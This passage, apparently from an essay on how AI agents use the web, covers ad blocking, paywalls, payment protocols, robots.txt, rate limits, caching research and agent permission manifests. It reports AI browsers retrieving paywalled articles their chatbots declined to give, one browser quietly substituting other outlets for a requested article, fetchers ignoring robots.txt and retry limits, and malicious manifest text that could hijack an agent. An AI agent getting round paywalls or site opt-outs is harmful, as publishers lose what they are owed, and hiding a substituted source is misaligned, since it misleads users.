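The German publisher Axel Springer spent years in court against Eyeo, the company behind Adblock Plus. In 2018 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that offering the program wasn't unfair competition, because users decided for themselves whether to install it and publishers could respond, for example by shutting out visitors who used it. Axel Springer also sued under copyright law, arguing that the blocker unlawfully altered its site's code inside the browser. In July 2025 the same court partly overturned a ruling for Eyeo and sent the case back to Hamburg to examine more closely what the copyright covers, leaving open whether the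 blocker's method infringes it.

The 2018 ruling also seems ethically right. A reader can decline to look at ads, a publisher can decline to serve her, and neither has a duty to the other to maintain the arrangement that happened to pay for the web. Whether lost revenue justifies refusing an agent is a separate question.

The comparison with ad blockers isn't perfect. Someone who uses an ad blocker still sees the magazine's name and may come back or subscribe, while an agent's user may never learn that the magazine exists. But an ad blocker exists to remove advertisements, whereas the traveller's agent avoids them only because it is doing another task.

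Publishers can reply that when a few readers ignore the ads, the others still fund the guide, but if agents did most of the reading, too few people would see the ads to fund it. The traveller would then have helped to end something she uses. Agents are still rare, but they are the fastest-growing part of the traffic to Cloudflare's sites, according to Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026).

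This is a serious worry about how to pay for free pages, but it doesn't mean that each visitor owes attention to the advertisements, partly because an agent couldn't provide it. If an agent loads the hotel's advertisement and waits one second, the hotel pays for a view that involved no person, and the magazine earns its half a penny at the hotel's expense. Publishers would do better to find other income, such as a charge for each fetch, than to insist on impressions that nobody sees.

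### Clicking without interest

An agent that clicks on an advertisement with no interest in it can cost the advertiser money, while one that ignores it only fails to give the response the advertiser hoped for. Suppose the hotel pays £1 per click instead of paying for impressions, and people click 400 times a month, for a bill of £400. If agents also click by mistake on 2% of their 20,000 visits, the extra 400 clicks double the bill without bringing in any more guests. If the hotel had capped its budget at £400, its advertisement might disappear halfway through the month, before some people who would have booked could see it.

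When the hotel pays per impression, an agent's pointless click costs it nothing directly. But automated bidding systems often treat clicks as a sign of interest, so the hotel may pay more for ads on pages where agents click.

An agent should therefore click an advertisement only when the user's task gives it a reason to. If the traveller wants a room in Lisbon and the hotel's offer fits, the click gives the hotel a real lead worth paying for. The agent should still treat the advertisement as a seller's claim and check the price elsewhere. It shouldn't click just to support the magazine, even if the traveller asks it to, because the hotel would be paying for a click from someone with no interest in its offer.

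Operators can prevent most false impressions by not loading display advertisements while an agent is in control, but the agent might then miss a useful discount. An operator could instead load the advertisements when the user has asked for deals, and identify the agent so that advertising companies can avoid billing for its views. The magazine earns nothing from the impression either way, but the agent can still help it by naming and linking to the guide in its answer. If the traveller books a hotel she found there, the agent can use the magazine's booking link so that the magazine gets its commission.

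## Paywalls and a subscriber's agent

If a magazine earns less from advertisements when agents read its free pages, it can put more of those pages behind a paywall. The traveller could subscribe for £4 a month and have her agent read them for her. Whether the subscription covers the agent's reading depends on what the magazine has sold her.

### What a paywall sells

A hard paywall shows the full article only to people who have paid. A metered paywall lets anyone read a few articles a month before requiring payment. A registration wall requires an email address instead of payment.

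Online publishers rarely sell copies of their articles the way a newsagent sells newspapers, even behind a hard paywall. Someone who buys a newspaper can cut it up or have a friend read it aloud without the publisher's permission. Online publishers usually sell a licence that lets a particular person read the articles, and perhaps keep a few for her own use. A metered paywall is also designed around one reader, because it counts how much she reads before she has to pay. A publisher earns nothing directly from articles behind a registration wall, but uses the wall to learn who its readers are so that it can write to them and eventually sell them a subscription.

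Agents disrupt the second and third of these bargains more than the first. An agent comparing bag fees could use up the traveller's free articles for the month before she reads any herself. If the agent registers with her email address, the publisher can write to her but learns mostly what the agent opened.

Paying subscribers are also worth more to a publisher if it deals with them directly. Dow Jones, which publishes the *Wall Street Journal*, expects agents to begin using its products on readers' behalf. In *Subscriptions in a world of agents*, its chief growth officer, Havens (2026), welcomes partnerships that bring in new readers but warns that AI platforms could end up controlling the data, the engagement and the money. In July he had been unconcerned about people reading the *Journal* through a chatbot, according to Roush (2026) in *How Dow Jones decides what AI can access*. The two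 remarks are compatible if he cares more about who has readers as customers than about where they read.

### What publishers' terms allow

The New York Times' *Terms of Service* lets readers copy certain articles for personal use but requires written permission to copy or store them for any other purpose. A summary on the traveller's own laptop seems to count as personal use. But a clause adopted in 2023 and quoted in Hypebeast's *'The New York Times' Prohibits AI From Using Its Content* forbids access "using automated means" without written consent. Read literally, this covers an agent that opens one article for a subscriber. The version effective from January 2026 also prohibits ignoring robots.txt, according to *Terms of Service* (2026) by Too Long Didn't Read, a site that tracks such changes.

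Dow Jones forbids subscribers to share their passwords with "any other person whatsoever". It also holds a subscriber liable for anything that any "person or entity" does with her password, including things she didn't authorise and things done by her "employee or agent". The drafters probably meant human agents, but "entity" would include the operator of an AI agent if the operator's servers log in for her.

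Business subscriptions often spell out the permitted uses. Euromoney's *News Subscription Standard Terms Americas EM Mar26* (2026) lets each authorised employee read articles on a laptop, phone or similar device, store them there for personal use, and print single copies. An operator's data centre, where a subscriber's agent might run, doesn't clearly count as a similar device.

Some publishers have started to sell access that suits agents. The publication Every lets subscribers use agents to reshape its stories, according to Abu-Fadel's *Axios and Every test publishing for AI agents* (2026). In Australia, Nine is testing a service that lets corporate subscribers query the *Australian Financial Review* and the *Sydney Morning Herald* from inside their AI tools, according to iTnews' *Nine trials AI access to news via MCP*. Hansen's *Silverchair launches multi-publisher MCP pilot, expanding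 access to research from independent publishers* (2026) describes scholarly publishers trying something similar while keeping their own access rules.

### How far one subscription stretches

Suppose the traveller subscribes and asks her agent to summarise the baggage guide. The agent opens one article, gives her four sentences and keeps nothing. One person has used one article, which is what she paid for. The magazine might still object under a clause against automation. It also loses a chance to interest her in something else on the site, though she could also have skimmed the guide in a minute and left.

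Even so, one widely used vocabulary has no obvious place for this summary. Lee and Becker describe three levels of use for which a site can state a preference. "Immediate" means storing and reusing nothing, "reference" means indexing, excerpting and linking back, and "full" means summarising and reproducing. Her agent stores nothing, which suggests "immediate", but it also summarises, which suggests "full". A summary for one subscriber has little in common with a copy for the public, so the labels would work better if they separated the two.

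Suppose the agent reads the magazine's whole archive of 6,000 articles overnight. A subscriber who pays £4 a month and reads 20 articles pays 20p for each. For the agent's reading, the same £4 comes to less than a tenth of a penny per article. The magazine can offer unlimited reading at that price only because people get tired of reading.

If the agent saves the archive, the traveller can cancel the next day and keep the whole product, which is plainly more than a month's reading. In the EU and the UK, saving it may also infringe the database right, which protects some collections against anyone who extracts a substantial part. The case is less clear if she wants every article on Portuguese trains and the agent searches the archive, reports what it finds and deletes the rest. She still gets only an answer to her own question. But she could never have read 6,000 articles in a night, and Pattison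 and colleagues defend delegation only within limits that would also bind the user. Nobody has stolen anything in this case, but a publisher could reasonably cap this kind of use or charge for it.

The subscription doesn't let an operator keep the guide and use it to answer other people, because the traveller never had the right to supply it to strangers. Publishers sell that right separately for far more than £4. Pattison and colleagues cite *Wall Street Journal* reports that put News Corp's deal with OpenAI at over $250 million and its deal with Meta at up to $50 million a year.

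If the traveller doesn't subscribe and her agent gets the guide's full text anyway, the agent isn't exercising any right of hers. The magazine has told her the price and she hasn't paid it, so she can't justify getting the text by saying that a weak barrier is the magazine's problem. She is free to learn the same fees from the airlines' own websites, because the magazine owns its wording, not the facts.

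### What AI browsers did

In October 2025, journalists asked two AI browsers, OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, for the full text of a 9,000-word article that *MIT Technology Review* reserves for subscribers. Columbia Journalism Review's *How AI Browsers Sneak Past Blockers and Paywalls* (2025) reports that both retrieved it. The same companies' ordinary chatbots said they couldn't. The test covered only one article, and the result may not have lasted. The technology site Gadgets 360 tried the same thing after the test was published and didn't get access, according to MediaPost's *Pushing Past The Paywall*.

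Atlas seemed to avoid articles from publishers that were suing OpenAI, but it tried to meet the request in other ways. When asked to summarise a *PCMag* article, it assembled an account from other material on the web. When asked for a *New York Times* article, it summarised reporting on the topic from four other outlets, three of which had licensing agreements with OpenAI. Using other sources is legitimate, but a reader who wanted the *Times* article needs to know that she got something else. Otherwise the operator's lawsuits and business deals can shape what she reads without her noticing.

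The journalists also looked at what happens to articles that subscribers open for an agent. OpenAI told users that it didn't train on pages they visited in Atlas unless they turned on a memory feature, and that it wouldn't train on pages whose owners had blocked its crawler. ChatGPT could still remember "key details" from them. Columbia Journalism Review found it unclear how much OpenAI was learning from paywalled text this way, and a subscriber who only wants a summary can't easily check.

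### How software can pay

The web has had a status code for payment, 402 "Payment Required", since the 1990s. The HTTP standard reserved it for future use, and sites mostly ignored it until AI companies arrived.

Cloudflare revived the code in July 2025 with Pay Per Crawl, a private test in which a site can allow, block or charge each AI crawler it recognises. A crawler that requests a page without offering to pay receives a 402 response with the price. If its request includes an offer to pay, it gets the page and the usual 200 code, as Cloudflare explained at the launch. Cloudflare collects the money and passes it to the site.

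The x402 protocol, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase founded, uses the same code but doesn't need an intermediary to run an account for each buyer. According to Ledger Insights' *Cloudflare unveils stablecoin solution for AI agent payments*, the client asks for a page, the server replies with a price and payment instructions, and the client pays and repeats its request with proof of payment. Payment is in stablecoins, digital tokens that usually track the dollar, which makes prices below one cent practical, whereas card fees would be larger than the sale.

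Cloudflare is building the Monetization Gateway, a product based on the x402 protocol that lets a site charge for a page, a dataset or a software tool. *Announcing the Monetization Gateway* (Lohe, Ridgely and Papper) reports that more than 25 companies belong to the foundation behind x402. The gateway was still in a closed test in October 2026, according to *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta* (Southern, 2026). Cloudflare's *Monetization Gateway beta* (2026) lists as sellers Cloudflare's own AI service, the search company Ceramic.ai and the investors' network Stocktwits, none of which is a magazine selling articles.

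Really Simple Licensing gives publishers a standard way to state which uses they permit, such as training or summarising, and what they want to be paid, but it can't make anyone pay. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Agents Are Coming for News. Can Publishers Reclaim Control?* notes that the standard needs wide adoption by publishers and AI companies. The article cites Wikipedia as a discouraging precedent, because AI companies scraped its pages for free until it complained publicly, even though it had offered a paid feed for years.

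### Why counting fetches goes wrong

A price per fetch is easy to administer because the site can count requests in its own logs. But Conroy, in *Making AI search smarter*, points out that an AI company might fetch a page once and cite it in thousands of answers, or fetch it repeatedly and never use it. Suppose the magazine has a baggage guide that rarely changes and a fares page that changes every hour:

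| In one month | Baggage guide | Fares page |
|---|---|---|
| Fetches | 1 | 500 |
| Answers that use it | 2,000 | 10 |
| Income at 1p per fetch | £0.01 | £5.00 |
| Income at 1p per answer | £20.00 | £0.10 |

Paying per fetch gives the magazine money even for the page that hardly anyone needed. Conroy adds that more than half of the crawling by well-behaved bots re-fetches pages that haven't changed. If those bots paid the same price each time, most of the money would go to pages they had already fetched. AI companies would then have good reason to fetch less often, and publishers' income would fall even if answers used their articles as much as before.

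Cloudflare therefore began turning Pay Per Crawl into Pay Per Use in July 2026. In one experiment, Ceramic.ai pays publishers when their work appears in its search results. In another, You.com's agents can buy a single premium article without a subscription. In the version that opened for testing in September, AI companies report their own uses and Cloudflare bills them, according to Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026).

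This measures value better but is harder to verify. A publisher can see that an AI company fetched its guide, but only the company knows how many answers drew on it, and the company saves money by reporting fewer. Chowdhury proposes that sites issue signed receipts for what they deliver, which would help settle disputes about delivery but couldn't prove what happened to the text afterwards. It's also unclear what should count as a use. Pachal (2026) argues in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for* that AI companies should pay for the library behind their answers as well as for the items that appear in them.

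A fetch is a more reasonable unit for an agent with one user. If the agent opens one article, tells her what it learned and deletes the text, one fetch is roughly one reading. In a price list meant only to illustrate the format, Chowdhury charges an agent one cent for a premium page. At that price, the traveller could buy about 500 articles for the cost of a month's subscription.

Publishers have disclosed little about what they earn from these arrangements. Weiss and colleagues count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023, but don't expect licensing to fully replace publishers' lost income. Pachal thinks the large deals are slowing down. Payment by use is spreading in research publishing, where publishers have agreed to open 20 million papers to agents through a start-up, according to Times Higher Education's *Publishers to share 20 million research papers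 with AI start-up* (2026). Perplexity gives publishers 80% of the fees for its Comet Plus subscription and pays them partly for agents' use of their articles, according to TechRadar's *Perplexity says its Comet Plus browser will save online journalism*.

### Should a subscriber pay extra for her agent?

A subscriber has a good case for reading however she likes. She has already paid for the guide, and charging her again to have software read it to her would make her pay twice. Publishers don't charge more for using a screen reader, which also turns a page into another form for one person. Her agent may even make the subscription worth keeping if she would otherwise never find time to read the magazine. If a publisher advertises unlimited access but blocks agents without saying so, she didn't get what she thought she was buying. Pattison and colleagues argue that American consumer law might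 treat that silence as deceptive.

The publisher's case rests on how much an agent can read and where the text might go. Publishers already charge companies and libraries differently from individuals, because more people use each subscription. Software that can read all night also uses a subscription differently, and it may need a different product. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *People Inc. builds custom APIs for AI agents*, reported that People Inc. is building feeds that give AI companies clean text, since its innovation chief reckons that 90% of an ordinary page is "junk" to an agent. Charging for such a service seems fair. Publishers also have reasons to distrust AI companies. Wagman (2026), in *AI is consuming human knowledge*, cites court filings in which an OpenAI researcher mentions a "hack" for the *New York Times* paywall and the company's president replies, "ah nice".

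These arguments mostly concern different uses, so a publisher can accept much of both. An ordinary subscription should cover an agent that reads what its user asks for, in roughly the amount a person might read. Bulk reading and reuse for other people should cost extra. The boundary will be arbitrary, but a publisher could state an allowance, say 200 articles a month, as phone companies do with data. It could also sell a cheaper subscription for human reading only, if buyers see the restriction before they pay. That would be fairer than changing the terms to ban agents for people who have already subscribed.

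### What an agent should do at a paywall

An agent should first find out whether its user subscribes. If she does and the terms allow it, the agent can open the articles she needs through her own login, or with a token that proves her subscription if the publisher accepts one. It should delete the text when it finishes, unless she wants a personal copy, and the operator shouldn't use the text for anyone else. If her request requires the whole archive, the agent should look for a search tool or a bulk licence before downloading.

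If she doesn't subscribe, the agent should not try to obtain the paywalled text. It can look for the facts in free sources, but should tell her it hasn't read the original. For the traveller's question about cabin bags, the airlines' own pages are probably better anyway.

The agent should ask her to pay when the article would make a real difference and no free source is good enough. The request should include the price, whether the payment renews, and why the article seems worth it. It can be as short as "This guide costs 5p and compares all six airlines." Pattison and colleagues think agents could make small payments practical, because deciding whether an article is worth a few pence takes people more effort than the money justifies. She could approve a budget in advance, such as 10p an article and £2 a month, and let the agent spend within it. She needs the monthly cap because the agent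 can't judge an article properly before buying it, and thirty disappointing articles at 10p each would cost her £3.

A subscription is a bigger commitment, so the agent should ask her every time unless she has clearly allowed it. The same goes for a registration wall. Registering is free, but the magazine may email her for years, so she should decide whether one article about cabin bags is worth it.

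## robots.txt, rate limits and the load agents impose

Serving a page uses a site's server resources even when the page is free to read, and an agent can request a great many pages. Sites reduce this load with rate limits, which they set for human browsing speeds, and with robots.txt, which was designed for crawlers. Operators now disagree about whether robots.txt applies to an agent that fetches pages while a user waits.

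### How a rate limit works

A server counts the requests from each network address, or from each account if visitors log in. Once a client passes the limit for a given period, the server answers with the status code 429 instead of the page. It can add a header called Retry-After, which gives either a number of seconds to wait or a time to try again. An overloaded server can send the same header with a 503, the code for a service that is temporarily unavailable, but the web's standards don't oblige a client to wait in either case.

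Counting requests by IP address works when each address represents roughly one person or household. With agents, many people may share one address, or one person's requests may come from many addresses. Suppose the comparison site limits each address to 30 requests a minute, and a search normally takes one request.

| What happens in one minute | Requests | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| The traveller's agent sends all 124 of its searches from her laptop | 124 | 94 |
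| 200 users of a cloud agent make two searches each through one shared address | 400 | 370 |
| 200 users make two searches each, and the operator sends six requests per search, nearly all from different addresses | 2,400 | 0 |

The limit slows the traveller's own agent as intended. If the agent sends 30 searches and then waits for the next minute each time, it finishes a little over four minutes after it started. But the limit also blocks most of the 200 people who share an address, although none of them searched faster than a person would, and it never affects the operator that sends the most requests.

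That last row is invented, but Chen and colleagues measured something close to it. In their tests, xAI's service sent 8,286 requests from 7,774 addresses, while OpenAI's used 235 addresses and Anthropic's used 47. They also cite Sayyid-Ali, Khan and Bhatti, who found that one question to an AI assistant could trigger 10 to 40 fetches, though not necessarily all to one site.

Counting by account would treat the 200 people fairly, but few visitors to a comparison site ever log in.

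### Does robots.txt cover a page that a user asked for?

The robots.txt standard, RFC 9309, sets rules for crawlers, which it describes as automated clients. It doesn't mention fetches that a user triggers, so operators have decided for themselves whether those fetches should follow robots.txt.

OpenAI writes that robots.txt rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User, because a user initiates its actions. This appears to be a change. In a 2025 test described by Corral, Singhal and colleagues in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, ChatGPT-User fetched the file and stopped when the site disallowed it. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reports that OpenAI has since removed wording that applied robots.txt to ChatGPT-User.

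Google gives the same reason for letting its user-triggered fetchers "generally ignore" robots.txt. These fetchers include Google-Agent, the name used by agents that run on Google's servers and browse and act for users. Perplexity takes the same position, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot*. Chen and colleagues found no statement either way from xAI. Developers who use xAI's search tool can exclude particular domains, but this leaves the choice to the developer, not the site.

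Anthropic is the exception in letting sites use robots.txt to keep out Claude-User, its user-triggered fetcher. It also supports Crawl-delay, an unofficial robots.txt line that sets a pause between requests. However, a separate page covers the browsers Anthropic hosts for Claude, so these promises don't clearly extend to an agent that clicks and types.

Perplexity has argued most forcefully for an exemption. In a statement quoted in Contrary Research's *Debating the open internet Cloudflare vs Perplexity*, it said its agents "only fetch content when a real person requests something specific". Chrome doesn't check robots.txt before opening the magazine's baggage guide, so it's hard to see why an agent should when the traveller asks it to open the same page.

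This is convincing for a single page but less so for a long task. Google describes a fetcher as a program that typically makes one request for a user. An agent that runs 124 searches, or follows links to pages the user has never heard of, behaves more like a crawler, even though it acts for a user. Perplexity also said that its agents use the content immediately to answer the user's question. Chen and colleagues found that the three services they studied most closely all kept pages and used them for other people, but they didn't test whether Perplexity does this.

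Sites can also argue that robots.txt is the only standard way to ask bots to stay away. Blocking them instead may also shut out human visitors. Anthropic warns site owners that blocking its bots' IP addresses may not work as an opt-out, because the bots then can't read robots.txt.

In *Crawlers And Agents And Bots, Oh My*, Kozak (2024) treats the dispute as partly about the word "crawler" in RFC 9309, and suggests either clarifying the word or writing separate norms for agents.

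Whether an agent counts as a "crawler" under the standard matters less when a site's robots.txt names it. If the file disallows ChatGPT-User everywhere, the owner clearly doesn't want that agent to fetch pages. A rule that disallows all clients is harder to interpret, because the owner may have written it years ago to keep search engines out of an unfinished part of the site. An agent should follow a rule that names it, and can give the user the link so that she can open the page herself. If only a general rule applies, it seems reasonable for the agent to fetch the page she asked for but not to explore the rest of that section.

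Many robots.txt rules that name a specific agent currently have no effect. Search Engine Journal reported that, in the first half of 2026, ChatGPT-User reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that had listed it in robots.txt, according to TollBit, which sells publishers tools for charging bots. TollBit counts any such request as a bypass, whether or not the operator has said it will follow robots.txt, so the figure doesn't show that OpenAI broke a promise.

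In the same data, 26% of sites in North America disallow Claude-User. Anthropic follows robots.txt, so its users lose access to the disallowed pages. A competitor that ignores the file can offer its users more of the web, which gives companies an incentive not to comply.

### What the KAUST researchers tested

The most detailed evidence on how these fetchers behave comes from Chen and colleagues, most of them at KAUST, a university in Saudi Arabia. Between September 15 and November 10, 2026, they ran two websites with identical pages. One was behind Cloudflare, with caching turned off so that every request reached their server. The other was directly on the internet, which let them check that Cloudflare wasn't causing the results.

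A typical page held two kilobytes of ordinary prose containing a few unguessable codes. The researchers gave an AI service the page's address and asked it to quote one of the codes. A correct answer proved that the service had read the page. Later, they asked for a different code. If the answer was correct and their server had received no new request, the service must have stored the page itself and not just its earlier answer.

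The researchers tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI through their developer interfaces, usually repeating each test at least three times. They handled Google separately because its tool often failed on their own sites. They also typed questions by hand into ten consumer apps, including ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Copilot.

Anthropic's fetcher had requested robots.txt in the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. It kept each copy for 60 to 70 minutes, so a site's new rule may not take effect for about an hour. The researchers never saw ChatGPT-User request the file. They couldn't attribute any robots.txt requests to xAI either, but they may have missed some, because they recognised xAI's page requests by a tag that robots.txt requests can't carry. Only one of the ten consumer apps clearly requested the file before its first page.

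The researchers conclude that OpenAI and xAI "do not honor robots.txt". But the file on both test sites allowed every client to fetch everything, so no service faced a ban. The conclusion is still a fair inference for OpenAI, because a fetcher that doesn't read the file is unlikely to follow it, and OpenAI has said that its fetcher might not. The inference is weaker for xAI. The tests also don't show that Claude-User stops when a site disallows it, and the main evidence that it does is Anthropic's own statement. Adding one disallowed page to each site would have tested all three services.

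### How the services responded to errors

Chen and colleagues also made their server fail on purpose and counted the requests that followed each question. A 500 is a general server error, which may go away if the client tries again. Retrying usually doesn't clear a 403 or 404. In an endless redirect, each address sends the client to another until the client gives up.

| Server's response | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
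|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3–8 | 1 | 5–7 |
| 503, asking for a ten-second wait | 3–4 | 1 | 5–7 |
| 429, asking for a ten-second wait | 1 | 1 | 5–7 |
| 403 or 404 | 1 | 1 | 4–14 |
| Endless redirect | 2 | 10 | 57–77 |

The paper's appendix gives narrower ranges for some of these errors, such as three or four requests from OpenAI after a 500 error, but the pattern is the same.

No service waited the ten seconds set by the Retry-After header and then tried again, but they didn't all burden the server equally. Anthropic's fetcher gave up, which added no further load, but its user missed a page that might have loaded ten seconds later. OpenAI's gave up after a 429 but retried too early after a 503, which Retry-After is meant to prevent. xAI's sent several overlapping requests regardless of the server's response, so the researchers couldn't identify any one of them as a retry.

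xAI's approach is especially wasteful with large pages. Its service downloads the whole page but reads only the first half megabyte. At six requests per question, a site would send 12 megabytes of a two-megabyte page to support an answer based on half a megabyte.

### One copy for many users

An AI service can avoid much of this traffic by keeping a copy of the page. In the researchers' tests, the ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral apps always answered a second person's question from the page they had fetched for the first. Grok did so in two runs out of three. Gemini reused a page only for the same login, and DeepSeek, Qwen and Meta AI fetched the page again every time.

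Sites can set rules for such copies with a header called Cache-Control. For example, "no-store" forbids keeping the page, and "private" forbids sharing it between users. The researchers tried 19 settings on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and for most of the study none made any difference. On October 17, Anthropic began fetching a new copy of "no-store" pages for every question, but it still reused pages marked "private".

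That label often marks a page meant for one person, so the researchers also checked whether pages leaked between accounts. They made pages whose content depended on a personal code in the link, and no account received another's version. They didn't test pages personalised through cookies, as most logged-in pages are.

Old copies can also mislead the people who ask. To measure the copies' age, the researchers asked for public numbers that only rise, such as the latest item number on a news forum. Google's answers were almost always current. OpenAI's were typically about an hour old, xAI's about eight hours and Anthropic's about eleven. A delay of eleven hours would do the traveller no harm when reading the magazine's baggage guide, but an air fare might no longer be available.

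The services also cache errors. After the researchers repaired a broken page, Anthropic's service kept reporting the error and didn't check the page again during the test, which lasted up to about 11 hours. OpenAI's didn't check again for roughly 25 minutes, and it still quoted the old error in 70% of trials after fetching the working page. A small hotel whose site fails for a minute could therefore seem closed to some users for the rest of the day.

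### Where the load comes from

Most of the evidence that AI overloads websites concerns crawlers. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in 2025 that AI bots accounted for about 35% of its page views but more than 65% of its resource-intensive requests, according to Chen and colleagues. Popular articles take few resources to serve because Wikimedia keeps copies in data centres around the world. AI crawlers often request articles that few people read, and those have to come from its main data centres.

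Small sites have less spare capacity. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report from January 2025 about a seven-person company whose website went down under requests from OpenAI's bot. The bot was a crawler copying the site in bulk, not an agent looking something up for a customer.

Crawlers also send far more requests than agents acting for users. According to Chowdhury, 79% of the AI crawling that Cloudflare classified in July 2025 was for training and 17% was for search, leaving about 4% for everything else. Fastly, another company that delivers web pages for many sites, put user-triggered fetches at about a fifth of the AI bot traffic it saw around the same time. The two companies serve different sites and may classify bots differently. By either figure, agents acting for users account for a minority of AI traffic, but nobody seems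 to have measured their share of the damage.

Agents could still overload a small site, because many users may want the same page at once. Suppose a newspaper praises a guesthouse in Lisbon, and 600 people ask an AI service about it within a minute. If the service fetches the page once and reuses the copy, the guesthouse's server receives one request. If it fetches the page for each person, the server receives an average of ten requests a second. If each question takes six requests, the average rises to 60 a second, which might be too many for a cheap server.

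### Preferences about use

The Internet Engineering Task Force is developing a way for site owners to specify more than "allow" or "disallow". Its AI Preferences group is writing two documents, a vocabulary for what automated systems may do with a site's content and a method of attaching those preferences to robots.txt or to the headers of each page. Chowdhury lists training and search among the uses the vocabulary covers. Both documents were still drafts in September 2026, and the group's charter rules out work on enforcement.

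On October 30, 2026, Anthropic began to recognise a "no AI training" signal based on the drafts. A robots.txt rule that names ClaudeBot, Anthropic's training crawler, takes priority over this general signal.

This would let the magazine refuse training and still appear in search results. It does little about agents, which fetch pages for neither purpose, and a preference about how they use the text wouldn't slow their requests.

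### A manifest for agents

Marro and colleagues propose a file that deals with behaviour instead. It is called agent-permissions.json, and a site places it at a standard address where agents can look for it, much like robots.txt. A site can also link a separate file to a particular page. The comparison site might publish these rules, written in the format that they propose:

```json
"resource_rules": [
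  {"verb": "click_element", "selector": "#search", "allowed": true,
   "modifiers": {"rate_limit": {"max_requests": 30, "window_seconds": 60}}},
  {"verb": "click_element", "selector": "#book", "allowed": true,
   "modifiers": {"human_in_the_loop": true}},
  {"verb": "click_element", "selector": ".no-agent", "allowed": false}
],
"action_guidelines": [
  {"directive": "MUST NOT", "description": "Hold seats the user has not chosen."}
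]
```

Each resource rule covers one kind of action on one part of the page. "Verb" names the action, which here is always a click. "Selector" identifies the button or link, using the notation web designers use to style pages. "Allowed" sets whether the action is permitted, and "modifiers" attach conditions to that permission.

The `#search` lines let an agent press the search button up to 30 times in 60 seconds. The `#book` lines let it press the booking button only after a person has confirmed. The `.no-agent` line bars the agent from anything the designer has given that label.

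The guideline at the end begins with a fixed phrase such as "MUST NOT" and continues in ordinary English. It covers conduct that isn't tied to a single button, such as holding seats, which an agent could do in several ways. A full manifest also states its version, date and author. It can list interfaces built for software too, and Marro and colleagues want agents to use these, where they exist, instead of clicking.

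An operator can enforce the resource rules in ordinary code. The agent's browser software checks the manifest before each click and blocks forbidden ones, regardless of the model's output. The guidelines are less dependable because the model has to interpret them itself. A malicious site could also write "guidelines" designed to take control of the agent, so Marro and colleagues advise operators to treat the manifest as untrusted text.

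The manifest doesn't block anything by itself. Marro and colleagues defend this because a small site could publish a text file without special equipment. They hope agent operators will comply to avoid blocks and CAPTCHAs, and that sites will direct their defences at agents that break the rules. They expect the file to suit shops, booking services and reference sites better than sites that rely on advertising, which lose money even when an agent follows the rules.

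The example rules set a limit of 30 clicks a minute but don't specify whether it applies to each agent or to all of an operator's agents together. If it applies to each agent, 200 users' agents could all comply and still send the comparison site 6,000 searches in a minute. A site would need to state a limit for each operator as well as for each agent, and have a way to tell which agents belong to which operator.

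### When load becomes trespass

American law offers sites one remedy aimed at load itself, trespass to chattels. This is an old claim against someone who interferes with another person's movable property, and courts have applied it to servers. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal court in California ordered a company that gathered auction listings to stop crawling eBay. The crawler made up only about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic, but the judge worried that others would crawl the site too if the court allowed it.

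California's Supreme Court took a stricter view of harm in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Intel sued a former employee who had emailed tens of thousands of its staff, and lost because the emails had neither damaged nor impaired its computers. Pattison and colleagues think reports of AI traffic overwhelming sites could strengthen such claims, but note that lawsuits are rare because harm is hard to prove.

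The traveller's 124 searches wouldn't come close. An operator whose users together slow the comparison site down for everyone else would be a more plausible defendant, if the site could show which requests came from that operator.

### How a considerate agent behaves

An agent can reduce its load on a site by avoiding unnecessary requests. Before it runs 124 searches, the traveller's agent could ask whether she would fly from all four airports. If she would use only two, it needs 62 searches. If the site also has a calendar that shows a month of fares on one page, it may need only two.

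The agent should also avoid fetching the same page twice. It can keep pages for as long as the task lasts, and the operator can share copies of public pages between users if the site's headers allow it. When a copy gets old, the agent can send a conditional request. If the page hasn't changed, the server replies with a 304 code instead of sending it again. Chen and colleagues never saw the three main services send such requests, although the researchers' own server supported them. For fares and other facts that change quickly, the agent should fetch a new copy before the user relies on the information, or say how old it is.

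If a server's response specifies a wait time, the agent should wait at least that long. If it doesn't, the agent can double its delay after each failure, from one second to two, then four, then eight. In either case, it should add a random delay of a few seconds. Otherwise, 600 agents that receive a ten-second wait at the same moment will all return at once and overload the server again.

After a 403 or a 404, the agent should stop at once. After three or four temporary failures, it should stop, tell the user what happened and offer to try later. It shouldn't switch to another IP address to escape a rate limit, because that limit may be a small site's only protection. It also shouldn't keep reporting an error for hours without checking whether the site has recovered.

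When the agent does need many pages, it should spread the requests out. One search every two seconds stays within the comparison site's limit, and all 124 take a little over four minutes. The delay is only a slight inconvenience to the traveller, who can do something else in the meantime.

An agent can't do all of this alone, because it doesn't know what other users' agents are doing. Only the operator can see that 600 people have asked about one guesthouse, so the operator has to count requests to each site across all its users and queue them when there are too many. It could put a user who is about to book ahead of one who is browsing. Chen and colleagues suggest a header that would let sites make the same distinction by marking each request as essential to the answer or exploratory. An overloaded guesthouse site could then serve the person trying to book a room and delay requests from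 agents that are only browsing.

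## Should an agent say that it is an agent?

The guesthouse can't set a limit for each operator, or complain to one, unless it knows whose agents are visiting. The agents could name their operators, but many sites use that information to turn agents away.

### Four separate disclosures

A request that an agent "identify itself" can mean several things. Suppose the traveller's agent is looking up fares on her airline's site.

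| What the agent discloses | What the airline learns | What the airline can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| That it is automated | Software is choosing the clicks | Leave its ad views off advertisers' bills |
| Its operator | Which company runs the software | Complain, or limit that company's traffic |
| Its user | Whose request it is carrying out | Check what she is entitled to |
| Its purpose | It is comparing fares for one person | Treat it differently from a training crawler |

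An agent can make any of these disclosures without the others. ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages at a user's request, discloses that it is automated and who operates it, but not who asked the question. When a browser agent uses the traveller's logged-in account, the airline knows whose account it is, but not that software is using it.

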